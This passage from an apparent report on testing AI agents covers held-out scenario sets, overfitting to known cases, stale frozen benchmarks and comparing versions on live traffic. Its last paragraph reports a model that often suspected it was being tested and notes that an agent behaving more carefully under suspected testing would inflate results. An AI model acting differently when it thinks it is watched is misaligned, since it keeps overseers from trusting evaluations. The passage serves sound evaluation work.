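These studies support using scenarios to reject bad versions, but not to forecast how well a good version will do with customers. A company can gather better evidence for its own agent by saving each release's test results alongside its first weeks of live results. It should also run the old and new versions on live traffic at the same time, because comparing this month with last month mixes the effect of the new version with changes in the traffic. Keeta dealt with this problem by comparing each version with GPT-5.4 over the same period. Releasing the new version to a small share of customers first limits the harm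 if the tests missed a problem.

### Known scenarios and changing traffic

Engineers who repeatedly adjust an agent until it passes the same scenarios may improve only its performance on those scenarios. *OWE-Bench* (2026) measured a similar effect when AI agents did the engineering. In physical engineering, their work scored 13 points higher on cases available during development than on hidden cases, and in machine learning it scored 15 points higher. The visible scores were still useful for choosing between attempts. Picking the attempt with the highest visible score gave 71% of the improvement over a random pick that picking the truly best attempt would have given. Known scenarios may therefore be more useful for comparing versions of an agent than for measuring how good a version is.

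The usual protection is a held-out set, which the team uses only to check release candidates and never to improve the agent. When a live failure produces several similar cases, the team can put one in the development set and keep another, with different customers and servers, in the held-out set. At Keeta, the failures used for training and the cases used for testing come from separate sources.

Freezing a scenario set makes results from different months comparable, but it doesn't guarantee that the set is held out from development. *ClawProBench* freezes its 68 scenarios but acknowledges that public release lets developers tune their agents to them, and it recommends adding new scenarios in stages and retiring ones that have leaked. Even a private set becomes a less reliable test if a team uses it often enough to choose between versions. Jiang and colleagues selected V5 from four candidates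 by their scores on the 559 cases, so V5's score on those cases is probably slightly inflated.

A frozen set also goes out of date. If a company starts using a new type of database, the cloud agent may keep its 96% pass rate while failing many of the new requests. A policy change can make old gold outcomes wrong, so Keeta's software rebuilds its test whenever the policy changes and then freezes it again. A company can keep one frozen set for comparing versions and a second set that it refreshes regularly from recent traffic. It should also track the share of live requests that don't resemble any scenario.

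Some models behave as if they suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one alignment evaluation. If an agent is more careful when it suspects a test, even a fresh held-out set will overstate how well it follows the rules. A company can check for this by comparing violation rates in tests and live traffic for the same type of request. If the live rate is higher, the company can't rely on the test result, though the reason may be that real requests are harder and not that the agent recognized the test.
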